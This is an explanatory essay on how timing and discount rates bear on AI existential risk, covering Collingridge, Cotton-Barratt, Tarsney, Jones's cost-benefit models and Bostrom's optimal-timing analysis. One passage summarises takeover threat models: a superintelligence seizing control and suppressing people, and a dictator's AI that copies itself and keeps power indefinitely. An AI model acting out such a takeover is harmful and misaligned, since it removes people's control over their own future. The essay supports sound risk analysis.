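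Another reason to start early is that few others are doing so. Greaves and colleagues point out that most institutions care mainly about the next few years, so many of the best opportunities to help then have already been taken. Someone who looks further ahead is more likely to find important work that nobody has started.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Some early choices are also hard to reverse. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies, workers and customers depend on it, and changing it has become slow and expensive. For example, a city could have limited cars easily in 1910, but hardly anyone then could have predicted its future traffic. Its planners understand the traffic today,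 but many residents now live in suburbs that depend on cars.

Whether to regulate now or wait depends on how likely regulators are to choose the right rule and how much harm that rule can still prevent. Suppose an AI system will cause 100 units of harm if nobody regulates it, and ignore the benefits that regulation might delay. A rule adopted today has a 60 percent chance of being the right one, in which case it prevents 80 units. In twenty years, regulators will have a 90 percent chance of choosing the right rule, but by then it can prevent only 20.

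If a wrong rule has no effect, acting today prevents 48 units of harm on average and waiting prevents 18. But suppose a wrong rule does as much harm as the right one would have prevented. Acting today is then worth 0.6 × 80 − 0.4 × 80 = 16 units, and waiting is worth the same, 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 20 = 16. Early action is therefore most attractive when people can undo it. A law that expires after five years unless legislators renew it is a safer early choice than one that creates a permanent agency with a fixed definition of AI.

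### One disaster in ten years and another in forty

Two problems can deserve different amounts of effort today if different numbers of people will work on them before their deadlines, even if everyone's life counts equally at every date. Suppose one disaster may happen in ten years and another in forty. Each has a 10 percent chance and would kill a million people, and researchers could prevent each by solving a different technical problem.

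Nobody knows how hard the problems are. Each might take between 100 and 1,000,000 years of one researcher's work, with the total equally likely to be in the hundreds, the thousands, the tens of thousands or the hundreds of thousands. Within that range, multiplying the work by ten adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success, so the first thousand researcher-years help far more than the tenth thousand.

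The world has 100 researchers who can work on either problem. They can do 1,000 researcher-years of work in the first ten years. They can do another 3,000 in the following thirty years, all on the later problem.

If all the researchers work on the nearer problem first, the chance of solving it in time is 25 percent. The chance of solving the later one is 37 percent, even though nobody works on it for the first ten years. If the researchers split the first decade equally between the two problems, the chance of solving the nearer one falls by 7.5 percentage points, while the chance of solving the later one rises by only 1.7. They should work on the nearer problem first, because the later one will get plenty of attention anyway.

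The table shows the best use of the first ten years under different assumptions.

| Assumption | Researcher-years on the nearer disaster | Researcher-years on the later disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Both have a 10 percent chance | 1,000 | 0 |
| The later one has a 40 percent chance | 800 | 200 |
| The later one has a 40 percent chance, but early work on it is half as useful because researchers are nearsighted | 1,000 | 0 |
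| Both have a 10 percent chance, but early work on the later one is ten times as useful because it trains more researchers | 650 | 350 |

The researchers give full weight to deaths that will happen in forty years, though a critic might conclude otherwise from the first row. If they learned that all research would stop after the first decade, they would divide their time equally between the two problems.

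### Cotton-Barratt's model

This example simplifies a model from Cotton-Barratt's *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), which compares safety work that would help if AI arrives within 20 years with work that would help if it arrives 20 to 70 years from now. Both periods are possible dates for the same event, so researchers don't know which deadline they face.

The value of a little extra work on either case is the chance that the case is real, multiplied by the chance that the extra work makes the difference. If the difficulty could be almost anything, that second chance is proportional to 1/*x*, where *x* is all the work that people will do before the deadline. The comparison therefore comes down to three ratios:

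value of early-AI work / value of later-AI work = *P* × *N* × *R*

*P* is how likely early AI is compared with later AI. *N* is how well aimed today's work on early AI is compared with today's work on later AI. *R* is how much work later AI will receive in total compared with early AI.

Cotton-Barratt collected guesses from a few researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The median guesses were 0.22 for *P*, 1.5 for *N* and 10 for *R*, which multiply to 3.3. By these guesses, an extra hour of work on early AI was worth about three times as much as an hour on later AI, even though early AI was less than a quarter as likely.

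In that model, work done today doesn't affect how much work others do later. In a second model, Cotton-Barratt supposes that each field grows in proportion to the work already done in it, so a 1 percent boost today is still a 1 percent boost at the deadline. The date then stops mattering, and the third ratio becomes the amount of past work on later AI compared with early AI. The median guess for this ratio was 3. The result is 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which slightly favours work on later AI. Cotton-Barratt thinks the truth is somewhere between the two models.

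The inputs are very uncertain. The first model gives 0.12 with the lowest guess for every ratio and 153 with the highest. The models also assume that returns diminish in one particular way, and Cotton-Barratt warns that a different assumption could change the answer a lot.

His probabilities are also out of date. Someone who now thinks AI is as likely to arrive in the next 20 years as in the 50 after that should replace 0.22 with 1. With the other guesses unchanged, the first model gives 15 and the second gives 3, so early AI has the advantage in both. The real advantage is probably smaller, because far more people have worked on the safety of current systems since 2015.

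Cotton-Barratt suspected that people neglect the chance of AI coming soon partly because they don't want to look foolish. If that chance is 1 percent, anyone who prepares for it will look foolish 99 times out of 100. It is hard to ask someone to spend twenty years on work that will probably seem pointless afterwards, even if the small chance that it will be needed makes it worthwhile.

*Are short AI timelines really higher leverage?* gives a reason to favour the later case. If AI arrives later, it will probably advance more gradually and give institutions more warning, so the future would probably go better by default. If that is right, preventing an AI takeover in the later case would preserve a better future, which partly offsets the advantage of working on the early case.

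### How long does the difference last?

In the earlier example of an AI-assisted coup, a law had a one-in-ten chance of staying in force for fifty years. If events cancel such laws at a constant rate, that rate is about 4.6 percent a year. The law then has a 63 percent chance of lasting ten years and a 16 percent chance of lasting forty, so it is worth four times as much against a danger ten years away as against one forty years away.

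Tarsney's *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* applies the same reasoning to the period after a prevented disaster. He imagines a donor with $1 million who can fund either public health programmes in poor countries or research on preventing pandemics that could end civilization. The health programmes would save about 333 lives, or 10,000 years of healthy life. The research might keep the world in a better state, in which civilization survives.

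The calculation has four steps:

1. Estimate how much the research raises the chance that civilization still exists a thousand years from now. Tarsney assumes that if humanity spent all its working time on survival until then, it could raise this chance by at least 1 percentage point. A million dollars buys two trillionths of that time, so the research adds 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, or two chances in a hundred trillion.
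2. Estimate how much better the world is in each later year if civilization exists. Tarsney's cautious figure is 6 billion years of healthy life, roughly today's level.
3. Allow for outside events that cancel the difference, at a yearly rate *r*. A later catastrophe might destroy the civilization that the donor had saved. Or, if civilization had died out, another intelligent species might have evolved and built a new one. After either event, it no longer matters what the donor did.
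4. Add up the remaining benefits. The chance that the difference has lasted *t* years is e^(−*rt*), so on average it lasts 1/*r* years.

The first two steps give an expected gain of 0.00012 healthy years for each year that the difference lasts. The difference must last about 83 million years on average to match the 10,000 healthy years from the health programmes. The research is therefore the better choice only if *r* is below 0.000000012.

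The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If people spread to other stars, the number of stars they reach grows roughly with the cube of time, so a difference that lasts ten times as long can be worth up to 10,000 times as much.

| Assumptions | Research wins if *r* is below | Average time the difference must last |
|---|---|---|
| People stay on Earth | 0.000000012 | 83 million years |
| People settle other stars | 0.000135 | 7,400 years |
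| People stay in the solar system, the research is 5,000 times as effective and the future is 100 times as valuable each year | 0.006 | 167 years |

Nobody knows *r*. Tarsney is fairly confident that it is below 0.01, and he can't rule out values so small that they hardly matter for trillions of years. He therefore argues that the donor should average over the possibilities rather than choose one. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that people will settle the stars and, if they do, a 1 in 1,000 chance that *r* is one in a million or less. The research is then worth at least 47 times as much as the health programmes. But almost all that value depends on both conditions holding, which has a one-in-a-million chance, and even then the research has only a tiny chance of making any difference. Tarsney is uneasy about basing the decision on such small probabilities, and many people would refuse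 to do so.

His figures have little direct bearing on AI because he ignores all benefits in the first thousand years, which leaves out everyone whom an AI catastrophe in 2056 would kill. Someone who cares about those people has reason to prevent the catastrophe even if the difference this makes doesn't last for millions of years.

The model is more useful for comparing different kinds of AI work. Preventing extinction makes a very lasting difference, because humans almost certainly wouldn't evolve again. Reforming an institution usually makes a difference for less time, because a later government may undo the reform, or might have made it anyway. If a researcher invents a way to test AI systems that others would have invented three years later, her work makes a difference for only three years. Her work could still be decisive if someone builds a dangerous system during those three years.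 That is more likely if the danger is close, which is another reason to leave some specific work on distant systems until later.

### A golf ball near the hole

Greaves and MacAskill discuss the "washing-out hypothesis", the idea that all the effects of our actions fade over time. They accept it for many decisions but not for AI. Greaves and colleagues explain the difference using the example of a golf ball on a windy green. The wind keeps moving the ball, so a small push soon stops mattering unless it sends the ball into a hole, where it stays.

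*The Case for Strong Longtermism* describes two ways AI could put the world into a lasting bad condition. In one, a superintelligence takes control from people and eliminates or permanently suppresses them. In the other, a dictator gets superintelligence first, uses AI police and soldiers to prevent any rebellion, and then hands power to a system that shares his goals. That system could outlast any human dictator because software can copy itself onto new machines indefinitely. Greaves and MacAskill argue that if the world is likely to enter one lasting condition or another, people can have a predictable influence by making a good one more likely.

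This argument is appealing partly because it doesn't depend on the value of creating future people. Someone who thinks extinction is no worse than the deaths it involves can still care whether the people who will exist anyway live under a permanent dictatorship.

To show how much might be at stake, Greaves and colleagues suppose that £1 billion in grants would reduce the chance of an AI catastrophe by 0.001 percent. With 100 trillion future people in expectation, a gift of £10,000 would then do as much good as saving 10,000 lives. The best health charities would save about four with the same money. But the 0.001 percent is an assumption, and it is what Aaronson's question was about. Even if we know how long an outcome would last, we may not know whether our actions would make the right outcome more likely. Arrhenius, for example, was right about a very lasting change but would have tried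 to influence it in the wrong direction.

If a lasting outcome is still far off, unpredictable events will probably undo whatever we do now, and we might do better to improve our ability to act well later. Action taken just before the outcome becomes fixed can determine what it is. A person who is sure that superintelligence is a century away therefore has good reason to prefer training people and building flexible institutions to designing controls for particular machines. Someone who thinks it could arrive in 2027 or in 2060 should do some of both, starting with the work that would be useless if done too late.

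## How much do discount rates change decisions about AI risk?

The choice of discount rate changes the weight of an AI catastrophe by a factor of two or three over a few decades, but it can change the weight by a factor of millions over centuries. If forecasters move the date of a catastrophe from 2028 to 2050 without changing its probability or size, it keeps 0.80 of its weight at a discount rate of 1 percent a year, 0.52 at 3 percent and 0.34 at 5 percent.

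That change is modest compared with the 167-fold gap in probability between the worried group and the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's project. If a sceptic adopted the worried group's probability, but assumed the harm would come 22 years later and discounted it at 5 percent a year, they would still give it about 57 times as much weight as before.

Suppose some damage begins 500 years from now and continues at the same level for a billion years. At a discount rate of 1 percent a year, the whole billion years counts for about as much as eight months of the same damage today. At 3 percent, it counts for about as much as seven minutes.

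Discount rates can affect decisions about near-term risks when the harm would last a long time. A permanent dictatorship that began in 2050 would do most of its damage much later. At 3 percent a year, its first century would account for 95 percent of its discounted harm, so it would hardly matter to the calculation whether it lasted one century or a thousand. At 1 percent, the first century would account for 63 percent.

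### The Ramsey rule

The formula that divided Nordhaus and Stern is known as the Ramsey rule:

*r* = δ + η*g*

The first term is pure time preference, and the second accounts for growth in consumption. An extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much if η is 1, and a quarter as much if η is 2.

With δ at 1 percent, η at 2 and growth at 2 percent, the discount rate is 5 percent. Only one percentage point of that comes from impatience, and the other four come from the expectation that later people will be richer, so an extra dollar will help them less.

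Parfit accepted the reasoning about richer successors as long as costs and benefits are measured in money. He thought an equal benefit might also matter less morally if it goes to someone better off. But both reasons depend on how well off people are, not on when they live, so they don't apply to later people who are poor. AI could make this a practical problem, because the owners of AI companies might get very rich while other people lost their jobs. For a group whose consumption fell by 1 percent a year, the same values of δ and η give a discount rate of −1 percent, so a dollar would be worth more to them later than now.

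He gave a similar reply to the argument from opportunity costs that people who receive money earlier can invest it for longer. That is a good reason to delay a payment if we lose nothing by waiting.

But many benefits can't be invested. In Parfit's example, a new airport would destroy beautiful countryside. People who enjoy the countryside next year can't save their enjoyment and have more of it later, so opportunity costs give no reason to count later visitors' enjoyment for less. The same is true of years of life. A person who dies in 2028 loses the rest of her life, and so does a person who dies in 2050. Investment returns affect how much it costs us to protect the second person, but they don't make her death less bad.

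### What would very fast growth do to the rate?

Some economists think AI could raise growth to 10 percent a year or more. At 10 percent growth, with δ at 1 percent and η at 2, the Ramsey rule would give a discount rate of 21 percent. A dollar in 2050 would then be worth 1.5 cents in 2028, instead of 34 cents.

This can be reasonable for ordinary costs. If people in 2050 are about eight times as rich, they can easily afford to repair a flooded road. But an analyst who applied the 21 percent rate to human extinction in 2050 would make two mistakes.

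One mistake is to evaluate the risk of human extinction with a discount rate that assumes the economic boom continues. The rate is high only because the analyst expects people in 2050 to be rich, and that reason doesn't apply if everyone has died by then.

The other is to forget that richer people would pay more to stay alive. *The A.I. Dilemma*, by the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), takes American consumption as about $40,000 per person and values a year of life at six times that, or $240,000. If η is 2 and consumption doubles to $80,000, the value of a year of life in his model rises to 13 times consumption, or $1.04 million. An extra dollar is then worth a quarter as much as it is today, so that $1.04 million is equivalent to $260,000 now, slightly more than the value of a year of life today.

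The growth term in the Ramsey rule should not reduce the weight of a later death. Growth makes each dollar worth less, but richer people will also give up more dollars to survive. Holding the value of a life at today's figure and discounting it at the full Ramsey rate counts only the first effect. Counting both leaves δ as the only discount.

### How much extinction risk is growth worth?

Jones built his model to ask when people should accept a risk of extinction in return for faster growth. In the simplest version, running an advanced AI raises consumption by 10 percent for each year that it runs, and each year also carries a fixed chance of killing everyone. The planner should keep running it as long as

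yearly extinction risk × value of a year of life ≤ yearly growth

where the value of a year of life is a multiple of consumption, starting at 6. If the yearly risk is 1 percent, the AI should run until this multiple reaches 10. If the risk is 2 percent, it should stop when the multiple reaches 5. The multiple is already 6, so nobody should start the AI at all.

Pure time preference (δ) doesn't appear in this condition because it cancels out. In the model, all the growth and all the danger arrive at once, and the survivors then enjoy the same high consumption forever. A higher δ therefore reduces what people stand to gain and what they stand to lose in the same proportion. It would not cancel out if the danger came long before or long after the benefits.

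The answer depends enormously on η. The table is for a yearly risk of 1 percent.

| η | Years to run the AI | Consumption afterwards | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33 percent |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4 percent |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2 percent |

If η is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, so growth can raise wellbeing without limit. If η is 2, wellbeing has a ceiling. On the scale Jones uses, an average American is already at 6 and even infinite consumption would not take anyone above 7, so the remaining gain is not worth much risk of falling to zero.

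Jones says he made up the risks of 1 and 2 percent for illustration. He also treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, although many people think extinction would be much worse.

### When time preference does matter

In his second model, the extinction risk comes once, when people adopt the AI, and the benefits spread out over time, so time preference now matters. Jones uses an "effective" discount rate, which is pure time preference plus the yearly death rate minus the yearly birth rate. His standard figure for this rate is 2 percent, and he assumes that consumption grows by 2 percent a year without AI.

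Suppose that η is 2 and that AI immediately gives everyone infinite consumption but doesn't help them live longer. At an effective rate of 2 percent, people should accept an extinction risk of up to 7.1 percent. The same formula gives a limit of 4.8 percent at an effective rate of 1 percent and 9.5 percent at 4 percent. A more patient society accepts less risk because it cares more about the ordinary growth it would have had without AI. No discount rate can raise the limit above one in seven, or 14.3 percent, because a risk of that size would cancel the gain from 6 to 7. But lowering η from 2 to 1.01 raises the limit from 7.1 to 93 percent.

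The result changes if AI also helps people live longer. Jones supposes that AI cuts the yearly death rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, which would raise life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The table shows the largest acceptable extinction risk, again assuming infinite consumption.

| | η = 2, death rate unchanged | η = 2, death rate halved | η = 3, death rate unchanged | η = 3, death rate halved |
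|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard discounting | 7.1 percent | 30 percent | 2.6 percent | 27 percent |
| Less discounting | 3.1 percent | 91 percent | 0.9 percent | 91 percent |

With less discounting, people should accept less risk from AI if it only makes them richer, but much more if it also makes them live longer. Living longer means a lower death rate, which reduces the effective discount rate from 0.55 percent to 0.05 percent. The future with AI is then worth about eleven times as much as the future without it, so a planner who maximizes the expected total value would accept up to about a 10 in 11 chance of losing everything.

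The 91 percent figure depends on a disputed moral assumption. Jones keeps the birth rate constant, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever, and he counts the wellbeing of all the extra people. To show that permanent population growth isn't essential, he gives an example in which the same number of people are born every year. Doubling their lifespans would then justify a risk of up to 50 percent. But that example also treats a world with twice as many people alive at once as twice as good. Someone who thinks protecting people matters more than adding more of them has no reason to accept either figure.

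### How much should a country spend on prevention?

In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that companies will build advanced AI and asks how much to spend on making it safer. Jones starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4 percent of a year's GDP, through reduced economic activity, in response to a disease that killed roughly 0.3 percent of those infected. Many AI experts think that advanced AI is at least as dangerous.

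American agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million, so removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual GDP per person (about $85,000). If the danger will arrive within one or two decades, people can spread the cost over those years. They should also spend less if the money will remove only part of the risk.

In his main calculation, he assumes a 1 percent chance that AI kills everyone in ten years' time. He also assumes that spending could remove at most half of that risk, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. If people care only about their own lives and discount the future at about 1 percent a year, they should spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years.

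The table shows how the answer changes when one assumption changes. The rows for higher discount rates come from putting those rates into the equation Jones uses and keeping the value of a life the same.

| Assumption | Best spending, as a share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| Main calculation | 15.8 percent |
| Discount rate of 3 percent | 13.7 percent |
| Discount rate of 5 percent | 11.6 percent |
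| Catastrophe comes in 20 years, not 10 | 10.2 percent |
| Risk is 0.5 percent, not 1 percent | 8.3 percent |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2 percent |
| Spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9 percent |
| People also care about one future generation as large as the present one | 29.5 percent |

Raising the discount rate to 5 percent matters less than halving the risk. The 20-year row is lower partly because people have twice as many years in which to spend.

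Nobody knows how much each dollar spent reduces the risk, and this is the weakest part of the calculation. Jones therefore repeated the calculation 10 million times with values drawn at random. The risk ranged from zero to 2 percent, for example, and the share of it that spending could remove ranged from none to all. On average, the best amount to spend was 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs, but zero in 33 percent, because the risk was very small or spending did too little to reduce it. The results show that a person can favour spending a lot without caring about future generations, but they don't measure how likely the spending is to be worthwhile, because the ranges are Jones's own guesses. He told Stanford GSB (2026) that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

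Jones says that Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley make the same point in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can justify spending large sums to prevent existential catastrophes, even if it gives no weight to future generations.

### Official discount rates

Governments already have rules for this kind of analysis. In January 2025 President Trump ordered his budget office to replace the 2023 version of Circular A-4, its guidance on judging regulations, with the 2003 version. This replaced a discount rate of 2 percent with a requirement that agencies show their results at both 3 percent and 7 percent. The higher rate is an estimate of what private investments earn before tax, so it is an opportunity cost of the kind Parfit discussed.

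The 2022 edition of the British Treasury's Green Book sets a discount rate of 3.5 percent for the first 30 years and lower rates after that. The 3.5 percent follows the Ramsey rule, adding 0.5 percent for pure time preference, 1 percent for the chance of catastrophes and other unpredictable events, and 2 percent for growth. For risks to health and life, the Green Book leaves out growth and uses 1.5 percent, for much the same reason that growth should not make a later death count for less.

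Suppose the American government could spend $10 billion this year on training inspectors for large data centres, and that this would lower the chance of AI killing everyone in 2056 by one in 100,000. In a country of 340 million people, that would prevent 3,400 expected deaths. At $10 million per death prevented, the benefit is worth $34 billion before discounting.

| Rule | Rate | Weight in 2056 | Value of the benefit today |
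|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, risks to life | 1.5 percent | 0.64 | $21.8 billion |
| United States, 2023 version | 2 percent | 0.55 | $18.8 billion |
| United States, lower rate | 3 percent | 0.41 | $14.0 billion |
| Britain, most other effects | 3.5 percent | 0.36 | $12.1 billion |
| United States, higher rate | 7 percent | 0.13 | $4.5 billion |

The programme is worth its cost at every rate except 7 percent. At that rate, its benefit would still be less than its cost, at only $8.1 billion, if the value of a life grew by 2 percent a year along with incomes. If the catastrophe were due in 2036 instead, the programme would be worth its cost even at 7 percent, with a benefit of $17.3 billion.

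The official rate can therefore decide a close case. But the programme's effect on the risk is much harder to estimate than the right discount rate. The programme would pass at every rate in the table if the inspectors lowered the risk by one in 10,000, and would fail even without discounting if they lowered it by one in a million. An official deciding whether to fund the inspectors would usually learn more by spending a month finding out what they could detect than by spending it arguing for a rate of 2 percent instead of 3.

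### What does waiting cost people alive today?

So far, a higher discount rate has usually weakened the case for caution. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, describes a situation where it strengthens that case. He asks when people should launch a superintelligence if they count only the interests of those already alive. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence that worked as intended could cure most of what kills them. He compares launching it to a dangerous operation on a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease.

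In his simplest calculation, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, because they would keep the low death rate of a healthy twenty-year-old. If the only choice is between launching superintelligence now and never launching it, launching gives people longer lives on average unless it has more than about a 97 percent chance of killing everyone.

People can also wait while researchers make the system safer. Each year of waiting lowers the risk from AI, but some people die who might have been saved. The best delay in years is

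(1/*s*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + δ + *s*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

where *p* is the chance of disaster if people launch today and *s* is the rate at which safety work reduces it. The yearly death rates before and after a successful launch are *m*₀ = 1/40 and *m*₁ = 1/1,400. If the formula gives a negative number, people should launch at once. The table gives the best delay when safety work removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year. The last column uses a longer version of the formula, in which each year of life after a successful launch is twice as good as a year now.

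| Pure time preference | Initial risk 20 percent | Initial risk 50 percent | Initial risk 50 percent, later life twice as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 0.7 years | 9.4 years | 9.2 years |
| 1.5 percent | 1.7 years | 10.4 years | 7.7 years |
| 3 percent | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 5 percent | 3.8 years | 12.5 years | 5.7 years |

In the first two columns, impatient people wait longer to launch superintelligence. Its main benefit there is centuries of extra life, most of which they discount heavily, whereas a failed launch would kill them soon. In the last column, they are also impatient for their lives to get better, so they launch earlier. Whether impatience makes people launch earlier or later therefore depends on what they expect to gain.

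One of Bostrom's simplifications makes short delays look more harmful than they are. He assumes a constant death rate of 1 in 40, so 2.5 percent of people die every year. The actual rate is about 0.8 percent a year, or 170,000 deaths a day, because most people are not yet old. The decision to wait another year depends on how many people will die in that year. With a death rate of 0.8 or 0.9 percent, an initial risk of 20 percent and no time preference, the best delay is about ten years instead of eight months.

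Bostrom also considers a pause after researchers have built a system but before they release it widely. He expects safety work to progress fastest then, since researchers can test the actual system. In many of his scenarios, people should move quickly to that point and then pause for a few months or years. He doesn't recommend this as policy, partly because a real pause might drive the work into secret or military projects, or become permanent.

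Bostrom's assumption that only existing people count has drawn the most criticism. On the forum LessWrong, readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that people alive today also care about their children's lives and about whether humanity continues, and that adding up years of life leaves this out. Bostrom replied that he sees his approach as only one part of morality, which is worth examining separately. Other readers pointed out that AI might produce something worse than death, such as permanent servitude under whoever controlled it. That possibility would lower the risk worth accepting at any discount rate. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls the support for faster AI development in Bostrom's paper abhorrent, although Haggstrom is 58 and so closer than most people to the kind of death Bostrom hopes to prevent.

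Another reader asked why the paper gives no probability that ordinary medical research will greatly extend life in the next few decades. Bostrom does consider what would follow if it did. Suppose people became confident that deaths from ageing would fall by 90 percent within five years, without superintelligence. They could then spend 50 years making AI safe with no higher risk of dying than they now face over about ten years.
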